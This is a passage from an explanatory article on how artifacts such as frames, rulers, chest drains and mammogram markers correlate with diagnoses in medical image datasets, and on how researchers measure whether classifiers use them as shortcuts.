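| Hair | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| None | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) | 0.42 | −0.17 |

The class ratio is more useful for judging what could go wrong with an individual image that has the artifact, while φ better shows how much a classifier could gain from the artifact across the whole dataset. By class ratio, "other" looks far weaker than frames, but its φ is not much lower because these artifacts are on 31% of all images. An artifact with a low φ can still cause errors, since a classifier that relies on frames could misdiagnose a patient whose benign mole has a frame around it, even if frames are rare in the dataset.

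### What happens when cancer is rare

In the balanced sample, 521 of the 625 framed images (83%) are malignant. The share would likely differ in a normal collection, because the researchers chose the sample so that half of its images are malignant.

The 2020 ISIC dataset is closer to practice. Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2020), in *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas*, report 584 melanomas among its 33,126 images, a share of 1.76%. Bayes' rule shows how the malignant share affects the meaning of a frame:

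P(malignant | frame) = P(frame | malignant) × P(malignant) / P(frame)

The bottom of the fraction covers framed images of both kinds, so it equals P(frame | malignant) × P(malignant) + P(frame | benign) × P(benign). If the artifact ratios stay at 26.05% and 5.20%, the result is:

(0.2605 × 0.0176) / (0.2605 × 0.0176 + 0.0520 × 0.9824) ≈ 0.083

About 152 of the 584 melanomas would have a frame, along with about 1,691 of the 32,542 benign lesions. Frames would be five times as common on melanomas as on benign lesions, but only 8.3% of the framed images would be malignant.

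| | Balanced sample | Malignant share as in ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are malignant | 50% | 1.8% |
| Class ratio for frames | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Odds ratio | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| φ | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Chance that a framed image is malignant | 83% | 8.3% |
| Chance that an unframed image is malignant | 44% | 1.4% |

The class ratio and the odds ratio don't depend on the mix of classes, so researchers can estimate them from a balanced sample. The two chances in the last rows and φ change with the mix, so φ can differ between two datasets with different malignant shares even when the artifacts don't.

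Even at the lower share, a frame raises the chance of malignancy from 1.4% to 8.3%, so a classifier can still use it to rank one image above another. The frame alone still gives an AUC of 0.60. Rotemberg and colleagues add that ISIC 2020 has a higher proportion of melanomas than doctors would see in the general population, so a frame would indicate malignancy even less reliably there.

### A hidden common cause

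A class ratio far from 1 does not show where the link comes from. Pooling images from different clinics can create such a link, and comparing the clinics can reveal when this has happened. Suppose two clinics supply 1,000 images each. At clinic A, a specialist centre, half of the lesions are malignant and 40% of the images in each class have a frame. At clinic B, which sees mostly harmless moles, 5% of lesions are malignant and 2% of the images in each class have a frame.

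| | Malignant images with a frame | Benign images with a frame | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Clinic B | 1 of 50 (2%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 201 of 550 (36.5%) | 219 of 1,450 (15.1%) | 2.4 |

Frames are unrelated to cancer within either clinic, but they are 2.4 times as common on malignant images when the clinics are pooled. This happens because clinic A supplied 500 of the 550 malignant images and also leaves frames in its images more often. Statisticians call the clinic a confounder because it is related to both the artifact and the diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio is 2.1 to 2.9, but it accounts only for random sampling error, not for the bias from pooling the clinics.

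The remedy is to calculate the class ratio separately for each clinic. A common way to combine the results is the Mantel–Haenszel method, which multiplies each clinic's number of framed malignant images by its number of benign images and divides by the clinic's total number of images. This gives 200 × 500/1,000 = 100 for clinic A and 1 × 950/1,000 = 0.95 for clinic B, which add up to 100.95. Swapping the classes gives 200 × 500/1,000 = 100 for clinic A and 19 × 50/1,000 = 0.95 for clinic B, which also add up to 100.95. The combined ratio is the first sum divided by the second, which is 1.

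Real data are seldom this clear. Splitting a dataset by clinic may leave too few images to tell whether an artifact is linked to a diagnosis. Clinic B, for example, has only one framed malignant image, so the interval for its class ratio runs from 0.14 to 7.3. Researchers also need to know which clinic took each image, and public datasets often omit this.

A link that disappears within each clinic is still a problem, because a classifier trained on the pooled images can use it. In the pool, 48% of the framed images are malignant, compared with 22% of the others. The classifier can do even better by identifying the clinic from other features, such as colour or sharpness. Ranking every image from clinic A above every image from clinic B gives an AUC of 0.78 without any information about the lesions, but is no better than guessing within either clinic.

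Bissoto (2024) draws the problem as a causal diagram in an ISIC workshop talk, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*. The disease determines the biopsy result and the medical features in the picture, while the hospital's way of taking pictures determines the artifacts. The hospital's participation in the dataset, which Bissoto marks as selection bias, links these two branches. The diagram suggests that the choice of hospitals can create the link even if each doctor photographs all lesions the same way.

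Chest X-rays provide a real example like clinics A and B. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the study behind the pneumonia classifier that could recognise a hospital by a metal token. In its data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network reached 0.815.

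Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. They assembled training groups with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one group the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was about ten times as high at one as at the other. Models trained on the unequal groups scored better than those trained on the equal group on pooled images from the same two hospitals, but not on the Indiana X-rays. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the hospitals and the overall pneumonia rate stayed the same.

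Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for the same effect in four public chest X-ray datasets and nine diagnostic labels. They trained a network on one hospital's images, added a second hospital's images, and measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the extra data lowered accuracy for the group with the worst results. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital would be right and fell where it would be wrong, as one would expect if the network had learned to guess that way.

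Even a small difference between hospitals can link an artifact to a diagnosis. *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics* (2022) describes networks trained on mixtures of two X-ray collections with varying shares of pneumonia cases. The networks tended to rely on text printed on the X-rays, even when pneumonia was only slightly more common in one collection.

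### Where the 4,001 images came from

The same problem probably affects the skin images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues state that the labelled images came from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC datasets, but do not give separate counts for each. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Study on Risk Level Classification of Melanoma* (2023) lists the two as independent collections, so it matters which one the cancer images came from.

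The project that produced the first half of the labels used a pool of 37,648 images. Judging by published totals, the pool appears to combine all of ISIC 2020 with only the melanomas from ISIC 2019. It has 5,106 malignant images and 32,542 benign ones, and ISIC 2020 has exactly the same number of benign images. Subtracting the 584 melanomas in ISIC 2020 from 5,106 leaves 4,522, which is exactly the number of melanomas that *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) gives for ISIC 2019. If the pool was built this way, 89% of its malignant images and none of its benign ones come from the older dataset.

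The 2025 study seems to use the same pool. Its data deposit, *Bias mitigation benchmark that includes two datasets* (2024), lists as a source a collection called "melanoma external malignant 256", which suggests that someone had added malignant images from elsewhere. The size of the test set also suggests that the pool is the same. In one test of a classifier, an average of 5,014.2 predictions changed, or 66.59% of the images, so the test set had about 7,530 images, which is 20% of 37,648.

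In such a pool, the source dataset would be a much stronger shortcut than frames. A program that called every ISIC 2019 image malignant and every ISIC 2020 image benign would produce no false positives and find 89% of the cancers, for an F1 score of 0.94. The three networks that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues trained in the usual way scored between 0.87 and 0.90. These scores don't show whether the networks had learned to recognise cancer or just the dataset each image came from.

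Frames may simply be a feature of the older dataset. For *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data*, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) wrote a program to crop the large black areas around many ISIC 2019 images. It cropped 6,226 of the 25,331 training images (25%) across all diagnoses, very close to the 26% of malignant images with frames in the hand-labelled sample. They explain that frames vary within ISIC 2019 because one of its three parts, HAM10000, contains images that its curators had already cropped around the lesion, while many images in another part, from Barcelona, are uncropped.

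The match between 25% and 26% is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because the program looked for black areas while the annotators also counted white borders and faint vignettes. Wegley and colleagues found vignetting on 36% of the same dataset. A better test would separate the labelled images by dataset. If frames depended only on the dataset, they would appear on around 5% of melanomas from ISIC 2020, about the same as on its benign lesions. About 29% of melanomas from ISIC 2019 would then need frames to bring the overall figure to 26%, and benign lesions in ISIC 2019 should have them about as often. If frames were linked to cancer, they would be more common on melanomas than on benign lesions within each dataset. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues have published all the labels, so researchers who can trace each image to its dataset could check the prediction for ISIC 2020. Checking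 the benign lesions from ISIC 2019 would require new labels, because the labelled images seem to include none.

The 8.3% calculated above with Bayes' rule is also uncertain, because it assumes that 26% of the melanomas in ISIC 2020 have frames. If the true share is nearer 5%, the presence of a frame in an image from that dataset barely changes the probability of cancer.

For harmless lesions with several photographs, Rotemberg and colleagues chose pictures so that the dates would be similar for patients with and without melanoma, to reduce differences in lighting and cameras between the classes. The melanomas added from outside had not gone through this matching, so adding them also undid some of it.

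Even a comparison within ISIC 2019 would not remove every difference between clinics. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each piece of ISIC 2019 metadata reveals about whether the lesion is malignant (utility) and how well a network can recover it from the image (detectability). The year and the image's height and width scored highest on the two measures combined. Image size has no medical meaning, but it can identify the camera or clinic. Their utilities were only about 0.05, yet in a test with an artificial feature of similar utility, the AUC could drop by as much as about 0.2. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect, so it is a less likely shortcut.

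Including the harmless lesions from both datasets reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. In *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble*, Ha, Liu and Liu (2020) describe training the winning entry in the 2020 ISIC challenge on both. Malignant lesions made up 17.85% of the older data and 1.76% of the newer. The final system had an AUC of 0.9845 on the combined images and 0.9600 on the 2020 images alone. Some of the gap may have arisen because the system could recognise the older images, since ranking by dataset alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. The older images may also have been easier to diagnose.

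### Testing many artifacts

The risk of accidental differences is a reason to label fresh images, and it also affects published comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues studied seven artifacts in two datasets, but two of the artifacts were absent from one dataset, which left 12 correlations with the diagnosis. They treated a correlation as worth showing if its 95% interval excluded zero. If none of the 12 links were real and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one passed this test. The number of comparisons grows quickly when researchers also divide the classes. Comparing seven artifacts across the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019 makes 56 comparisons, and about three would pass by chance if none of the links were real.

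The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The weakest difference in the 4,001 images is for hair. If hair and diagnosis were unrelated, a difference at least that large would occur in about 0.45% of samples. That is below the threshold for the five rows in the table (1%) but just above the threshold for 12 comparisons (0.42%). The count has to include every artifact the researchers looked at, even those they left out because they seemed unrelated to diagnosis. The other four differences would remain significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons, though clustering by clinic would weaken the evidence for them all.

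Rare artifacts are the most likely to mislead someone who sorts artifacts by class ratio. Suppose that ink appears on three of 200 malignant images and on none of 200 benign ones. The class ratio is infinite, which puts ink at the top of the list. But if ink had nothing to do with the diagnosis, all three images with ink would still fall in the same class about a quarter of the time. With large samples, a difference as small as the one for hair can be statistically significant but have little effect on a classifier.

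A second round of labelling is often more convincing than a correction, and the images were labelled for frames in two rounds. In the first half of the labels, frames appeared on 25% of the malignant images and 6% of the benign ones. Subtracting the first half from the totals gives about 27% of the malignant images and between 4% and 5% of the benign ones in the second half. The difference was at least as large the second time, so it was not due to chance in the first sample. But both halves probably came from the same pool, so a difference between the two ISIC datasets would have shown up in both.

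## What has hand labelling found in skin images and X-rays?

Hand labelling has found links between artifacts and skin cancer, but most are weaker than the fivefold ratio for frames. The best-studied link is in chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube in the chest to treat it.

### Seven artifacts in skin images

Bissoto and colleagues labelled their seven artifacts to find out why networks in earlier experiments had separated malignant from benign lesions far better than chance even when a black box hid the lesion. Something else in the pictures had to be related to the diagnosis, and artifacts such as dark corners, rulers and ink were the obvious candidates. However, none of the seven had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis.

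The ISIC and Atlas samples were large enough to reveal a strong link between an artifact and the diagnosis. If the two are unrelated, their measured correlation will be within about 0.04 of zero in 95% of samples the size of the ISIC set (2,594 images), and within about 0.07 in 95% of samples the size of the Atlas set (872 images). A correlation of 0.29, like the one for frames in the balanced sample, would have been obvious in either. A rare artifact can have a high class ratio even when its correlation with the diagnosis is modest.

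Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for the puzzle. One is that networks add up many weak cues. An artifact that appears on 30% of malignant images and 20% of benign ones would by itself give an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. With seven such artifacts, each occurring independently, counting the artifacts in each image would give an AUC of 0.66. The gain would be smaller if the artifacts tended to occur together.

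The other explanation is that the networks use features that people cannot see, such as slight differences in equipment or in how a clinic takes its pictures. Bissoto and colleagues think this is more likely, but that both could be true.

They did not test the two possibilities against each other, and there is some evidence for each. They trained networks to recognise each of the seven artifacts, and the networks did well even with 90% of the image hidden, so a classifier could easily pick up the weak cues. On the other hand, an annotator looking for rulers and ink would not notice an image's dimensions or year, which Drenkow and colleagues identified as likely shortcuts in ISIC 2019.

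Buler and colleagues reached a seemingly different result, finding that the frequency of artifacts differs significantly between types of lesion. Their labels are for the part of the 2018 challenge in which programs name the type of lesion instead of only separating malignant from benign. Comparing types can reveal links that a two-way split hides. For example, if rulers were common in images of melanomas but rare in images of other skin cancers, the two could cancel out when all malignant lesions are counted together.

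Like the difference for hair in the balanced sample, these differences may be statistically significant but modest. According to ISIC's *Challenge 2018*, the training set has 10,015 images, enough to make even small differences significant. The images show only 7,470 lesions, so a test that treats repeat images of the same lesion as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

### Why results differ between skin image collections

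An artifact can be common in one collection and rare in another. In the balanced sample of 4,001 images, rulers (25%) were more common than frames (16%). In ISIC 2019, Wegley and colleagues found the reverse, with vignetting more than twice as common as rulers. The teams used different definitions and sampled different images.

Wegley and colleagues do not give artifact counts for each diagnosis, but each mask file is named after the original image, with a suffix for the type of artifact. Other researchers can therefore match the masks to ISIC's diagnoses and calculate class ratios for vignetting and ink in all 25,331 images. Rulers would take more work because rulers and hair are in the same mask files.

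Pewton and colleagues note that photographers can zoom in or crop, so two clinics with the same dermatoscope may produce very different numbers of frames. If curators crop the images before releasing a dataset, an annotator may find no link between frames and cancer even though the clinics' original images had one.

Findings on coloured patches depend largely on whether the collection includes the mole images that brought the patches into the ISIC Archive. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, used the archive when it held just over 23,000 images. Several thousand had large coloured disks near a mole, and early experiments showed that their networks were using the disks as cues. The Atlas has no patches, so it cannot be used to look for a link between patches and diagnosis.

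Researchers also disagree about which lesions to include. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* uses ISIC 2019 but leaves out basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, so that melanoma is the only cancer. Melanoma is also the only cancer in the ISIC images that Bissoto and colleagues labelled. A study that counts all three cancers as malignant could get a different result for the same artifact, for instance if doctors mark carcinomas with ink less often than melanomas.

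The artifacts in a collection also depend on its purpose. The Atlas is a teaching resource with many difficult cases and exceptions to the usual patterns, so its artifacts partly reflect which cases its makers chose to teach.

Some artifacts are too rare to give stable results. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes labels for surgical ink and rulers in the 2017 and 2020 ISIC datasets. The numbers of images with and without these artifacts were so unequal that the researchers had to give the rarer group extra weight to keep training stable. Weighting can help a network learn from a few marked images, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in a class ratio calculated from them.

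### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on any X-ray they take while it is in place.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) inspected ChestXray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its makers had labelled the images without looking at them, using software that searched radiologists' written reports for keywords such as "pneumothorax" and ignored those that a report ruled out.

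Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, first browsed about 100 images for each label to learn what problems to expect, then checked whether the finding named in the label was visible in 50 other images for each label. Under a lenient rule, any image that could plausibly show the finding was accepted, while a stricter rule was closer to normal medical practice. For some labels, the dataset's makers had published their own accuracy estimates, based on how well the software read the reports in another dataset.

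| Label | Correct (lenient rule) | Correct (stricter rule) | Makers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | None |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 26% | None |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | None |

Most labels were less accurate than their makers had estimated. Oakden-Rayner explains that a radiologist's report doesn't list everything the image shows. The radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that would not interest the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Software can therefore read the report perfectly and still give the image the wrong label.

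Chest drains appeared in 80% of the positive pneumothorax cases. Many of these images showed no other sign of a pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked and the lung had expanded again. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct, even though pneumothorax looks like one of the most reliable labels.

The 60% figure is rough. If 40 of the 50 images had drains, the 60% is based on only ten images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The high share of drains is more certain, because a later count of the pneumothorax cases in the whole test set also gave 80%.

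The inspection also found that in 86% of the images labelled with emphysema, a lung disease, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had not distinguished the two conditions, whose names share a keyword. Air under the skin is a real medical finding, but a classifier trained on these labels would learn to report it as lung disease. It would also do well on test images with the same labelling error.

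About 43% of the patients had more than one X-ray, and their images make up 84% of the collection. Only 151 patients had more than 50 each, but they account for 10,812 images, or about 10%. Oakden-Rayner suggests that many of the repeats came from intensive care, where patients may have an X-ray every day and little changes from one to the next. The same drain in the same patient could therefore appear in the dataset many times.

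### Which collapsed lungs did the classifier miss?

In the same year, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found the drain problem again by looking at a classifier's mistakes. "Hidden stratification" is the paper's term for subgroups within a class that the labels do not separate, here patients with and without a drain. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing network that reproduced well-known results on ChestXray14, and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain.

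The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set had a drain, and the researchers calculated the AUC for each group. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without, and 0.87 overall. The network therefore ranked a pneumothorax case below an image without a pneumothorax label 6% of the time if the patient had a drain and 23% of the time if not.

Such a classifier would be most useful for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. A patient with a drain is usually in much less danger, and the doctors who put it in already know about the problem. If a hospital chose the software or a regulator approved it based on the overall AUC of 0.87, the software could perform far worse than that on patients without a drain.

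The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network was looking at the drains, because wrong labels could also have caused it. Suppose that 40% of the images labelled pneumothorax but without a drain show no pneumothorax, and that the network ranks these images like any others without one. Even if it ranked the genuine cases with an AUC of 0.94, its AUC for the whole group would be only:

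0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

This almost exactly matches the observed figure, although the 40% comes from very few images. An untreated pneumothorax may also be small and hard to see. Researchers would need to add or remove drains in otherwise unchanged images to tell these explanations apart.

Both studies also examined MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder from Stanford Hospital, and found a similar gap that no artifact seems to explain. Radiologists had labelled each examination as normal or abnormal during their usual work. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 examinations without seeing these labels, and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal but only 60% of those with worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then trained a network on the original labels, and its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints, which show subtle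 signs and are poorly labelled.

The network did best on implanted hardware such as joint replacements, with an AUC of 0.98. In MURA, an X-ray that shows hardware counts as abnormal, so the hardware isn't a misleading artifact. But in a program meant to find new fractures, a metal plate would be much like a chest drain, because it shows that a surgeon has already treated the patient.

### The same gap in a second dataset

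In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students with no experience of medical images looked for drains until they had found 300 pneumothorax images that showed one. The researchers trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 other CheXpert images, half of them labelled pneumothorax, and repeated the training three times for each training set size.

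They then tested each network on three sets of 600 images. Every set had 300 images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain and 300 with a pneumothorax. In the first set, half of the pneumothorax cases had drains, in the second all of them did, and in the third none did. They also built three matching sets from the NIH images, using a radiologist's drain labels.

| Test images | Training images | AUC, half with drains | AUC, all with drains | AUC, none with drains |
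|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| NIH | 24,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

In every test, the networks did better on patients with drains than on those without. Training on six times as many images raised the AUC for patients without drains by about 0.07 in both datasets, but the gap shrank only from 0.10 to 0.08 on the CheXpert images and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH images.

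Testing the classifier on another hospital's images would not be enough to expose the problem, because doctors at both hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains. The networks were trained without any NIH images, yet their AUC was much higher for NIH patients with drains than for those without. To see the problem, researchers need to know which images have drains, and neither dataset came with that information.

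The overall score also depends heavily on the choice of test images. If the comparison images stay the same, the AUC for a mixed group of patients is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. For the largest CheXpert training set, the average of 0.85 (with drains) and 0.77 (without) is 0.81, which matches the measured result. A test set with more drains would therefore give the same network a higher score.

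By the same arithmetic, the 2019 results should give an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87. Those figures cannot all refer to the same images and labels, so the exact size of the 2019 gap is uncertain. The repeat's figures are more consistent and show a smaller gap on CheXpert. But software had also labelled the CheXpert images from written reports, so wrong labels could again explain part of the gap. And because none of the comparison images had a drain, the tests could not show how often a network would raise a false alarm for a patient who has a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung.

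### Markers and implants in mammograms

Mammograms (X-rays of the breast) often show marks that staff add during the examination. A round marker on the skin shows where a mole is, and a triangular one shows where someone has felt a lump. Staff may also press a suspicious area with a small device to see it more closely, which is called spot compression, and the device appears in the image.

In *Radio-opaque Artefacts in Digital Mammography*, Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024) labelled these three artifacts, along with breast implants and devices such as pacemakers, in 22,012 of the 398,458 mammograms in EMBED, a public collection. About 22% of the labelled images had round markers and 5% had triangular ones. These shares do not apply to EMBED as a whole, because the researchers chose only the first images at random. They then used a network trained on the early labels to find more images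 with artifacts and more that were easy to confuse with them.

To estimate the shares for the whole collection, they trained a second network on the hand labels and ran it on every image. Its average AUC on held-out labelled images was 0.993. They then compared mammograms that had a normal screening result to all the others. The second group includes harmless findings as well as suspected and confirmed cancers, so it is much broader than a cancer class.

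| Artifact | Normal (301,416 images) | Not normal (97,042 images) | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot compression | 2.2% | 28.2% | 12.6 |
| Triangular marker | 1.3% | 7.7% | 6.2 |
| Pacemaker or other device | 0.26% | 0.32% | 1.2 |
| Breast implant | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.7 |
| Round marker | 10.5% | 7.4% | 0.7 |

The two ratios are high because staff use spot compression and triangular markers when they already suspect that something is wrong, as with ink around a suspicious mole. Round markers only mark moles, and they are somewhat less common on abnormal images.

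The ratio for pacemakers and other devices is the least certain. The network found them in only about 1,100 images, so false alarms at a rate of even 0.1% would account for more than a third of those detections. When researchers use software to extend hand labels to a larger collection, even a very good detector can be wrong about much of what it finds if the artifact is rare.

Schueppert and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the normal mammograms from the others, leaving out images with spot compression. Its AUC was 0.86 both overall and on images with round markers, but 0.79 on those with triangular markers. It classed most normal images with a triangle as not normal. The network may have learned to use the triangle as a shortcut, or it may have been reacting to the harmless lump beneath the marker.

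The classifier did even worse on images with implants, where its AUC was 0.72 and it again raised many false alarms. Implants are slightly more common on normal images, so a network that had learned this correlation would make the opposite mistake and call too many of these images normal. The implants may instead cause the errors by hiding tissue or changing the image's brightness. An artifact can therefore cause errors without being a shortcut, and researchers who label only artifacts with high class ratios could overlook it.

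### Arrows and other hints in exam questions

Newer AI models can answer written questions about medical images, and researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions from medical exams and journals. An arrow that points to a tumour can make such a question easier, even if arrows are not correlated with tumours across the dataset. Annotators therefore have to judge each image together with its question. For example, an arrow is a necessary part of a question about what it points to.

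Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 questions and 13,940 images from six collections. They found arrows, circles or other added marks on 4,970 images (36%), leftover text on 5,645 (40%), and medical devices or materials on 955 (7%). An AI model, GPT-5.4, did most of the screening, and medical experts checked samples of the later results. The figures are therefore counts of possible hints that people have not confirmed.

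Few of the marks were clear hints. A broad first search found 2,605 candidates, and a stricter review cut these to 1,088, partly by removing calipers, the small crosses that staff place on a scan to measure something. Of those that remained, 856 pointed directly to the finding the question was about and were not needed to understand it. Leaving out calipers makes the count conservative, because a pair of crosses on either side of a lump also shows where to look.

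To test whether the hints affected accuracy, Wang and colleagues used image-editing software to remove them from 200 images and asked 16 versions of AI models the same questions before and after. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. The largest drop they highlight was 3.75 points, equivalent to seven or eight of the 200 questions, for a version of the Qwen3.5 model. Some models often mentioned the arrows when explaining their answers but did about as well without them, so a model's explanation did not reliably show whether its accuracy depended on the hint.

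The wording of the questions was a much larger problem. Thirteen versions of models with downloadable weights averaged 63% accuracy with the image and 54% without it. Wang and colleagues used these and other checks to select 1,000 harder questions, on which accuracy without the image fell to 5%.

They also looked for devices that reveal the diagnosis by showing how doctors had treated the patient, such as chest drains. They confirmed only nine of 1,347 candidates and judged another 48 borderline. They removed the confirmed cases from the new set instead of editing the images, because erasing a tube or metal plate from an image can change its medical content.

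## Does a model use the artifacts that the labels point to?

A network may not have learned to use an artifact, even if the artifact correlates with a diagnosis in the training images. The lesion may be a clearer signal, or another feature of the images, such as the colour of a clinic's lighting, may carry the same information and be easier to learn. An artifact that is equally common in both classes can also strongly affect a network's output, for instance because it looks like part of a lesion. Label counts therefore suggest which artifacts to investigate, but researchers have to test the trained network to find out whether it uses them.

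### Comparing images with and without the artifact

The simplest test requires only the labels and no image editing. Researchers split the test images by whether they contain the artifact and measure the network's performance on each group, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for chest drains. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as clinic, lesion size, case difficulty or the accuracy of the diagnoses.

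These other differences can be large. Pewton and colleagues at Manchester Metropolitan University sorted 10,250 skin images by whether they had dark corners. In the balanced collection they started from, dark corners appeared on 2,062 melanomas but only 569 other lesions. They trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, so it could not have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma. Its AUC was 0.88 on 614 further images without dark corners, but only 0.61 on 4,124 images with them.

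Dark corners are probably not the only cause of the drop in the network's performance. The researchers grouped the images by the size of the corners, and the AUC was still only 0.65 for the 484 images in which the corners covered less than 1% of the picture. Such small shadows are unlikely to have caused most of the drop. The images probably differ in some other way, possibly because 1,493 of the 2,062 non-melanoma test images came from outside the balanced collection, which did not contain enough harmless lesions with dark corners.

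Comparing images within one clinic helps only with differences that someone has recorded. A more direct approach is to keep the lesion the same and change only the artifact.

### Counterfactual bias insertion

In counterfactual bias insertion, researchers add an artifact to images and count how many of the network's predictions change. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2021), in *Towards Explainable Classifiers Using the Counterfactual Approach*, proposed adding artifacts because removing them cleanly is difficult. The test has three steps:

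1. Run the trained network on every test image and store the predicted class.
2. Add the artifact to every image and run the network again.
3. Compare the two predictions for each image.

For image number k, the result is:

switched(k) = 1 if c(x_k) ≠ c(x_k′), and 0 otherwise

Here x_k is the original image, x_k′ is the same image with the artifact, and c is the class that the network predicts. The share of switched predictions is the mean of switched(k) over all the images. The formula doesn't use the true diagnosis, so a switch may introduce a mistake or correct one. For this reason, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also compared the F1 score before and after inserting the artifact.

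They tested three kinds of network. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The researchers inserted five different frames and five different rulers, one at a time, and averaged the results. These are the figures for networks trained in the usual way:

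| Artifact | Network | Predictions switched | Main direction | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 99% to malignant | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Frame | EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 95% to malignant | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Frame | ViT | 66.6% | 100% to malignant | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Ruler | DenseNet121 | 1.9% | 79% to benign | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Ruler | EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% | 97% to benign | 0.88 | 0.77 |
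| Ruler | ViT | 2.5% | 93% to benign | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The ViT had the highest F1 score of the three models before the researchers added frames and the lowest afterwards, so the problem was not visible in its score on ordinary test images. The F1 score fell so far because most of the test images are benign. If the test set had the same mix as the whole pool, it contained about 1,000 malignant images and 6,500 benign ones. Adding a frame changed about 5,000 predictions from benign to malignant, so false alarms would have outnumbered the cancers by nearly five to one.

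Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues suspect that the ViT is more sensitive to frames because it relates distant parts of the image, and a frame surrounds the whole image. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The comparison of three networks can't separate the effect of the networks' design from the effect of their training settings, which also differed.

The figures for rulers look small partly because few predictions could switch. Rulers mostly move predictions from malignant to benign, and only about 1,000 test images are malignant. The switches to benign equal roughly 11% of that number for DenseNet121, 16% for EfficientNet-B2 and 17% for the ViT. Some of these switches would be missed cancers and others corrected false alarms, which explains how the ViT could have the most switches but the smallest fall in F1. Given its F1 scores, roughly half of the ViT's switches to benign were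 probably corrections.

### Why do the results for frames vary so much?

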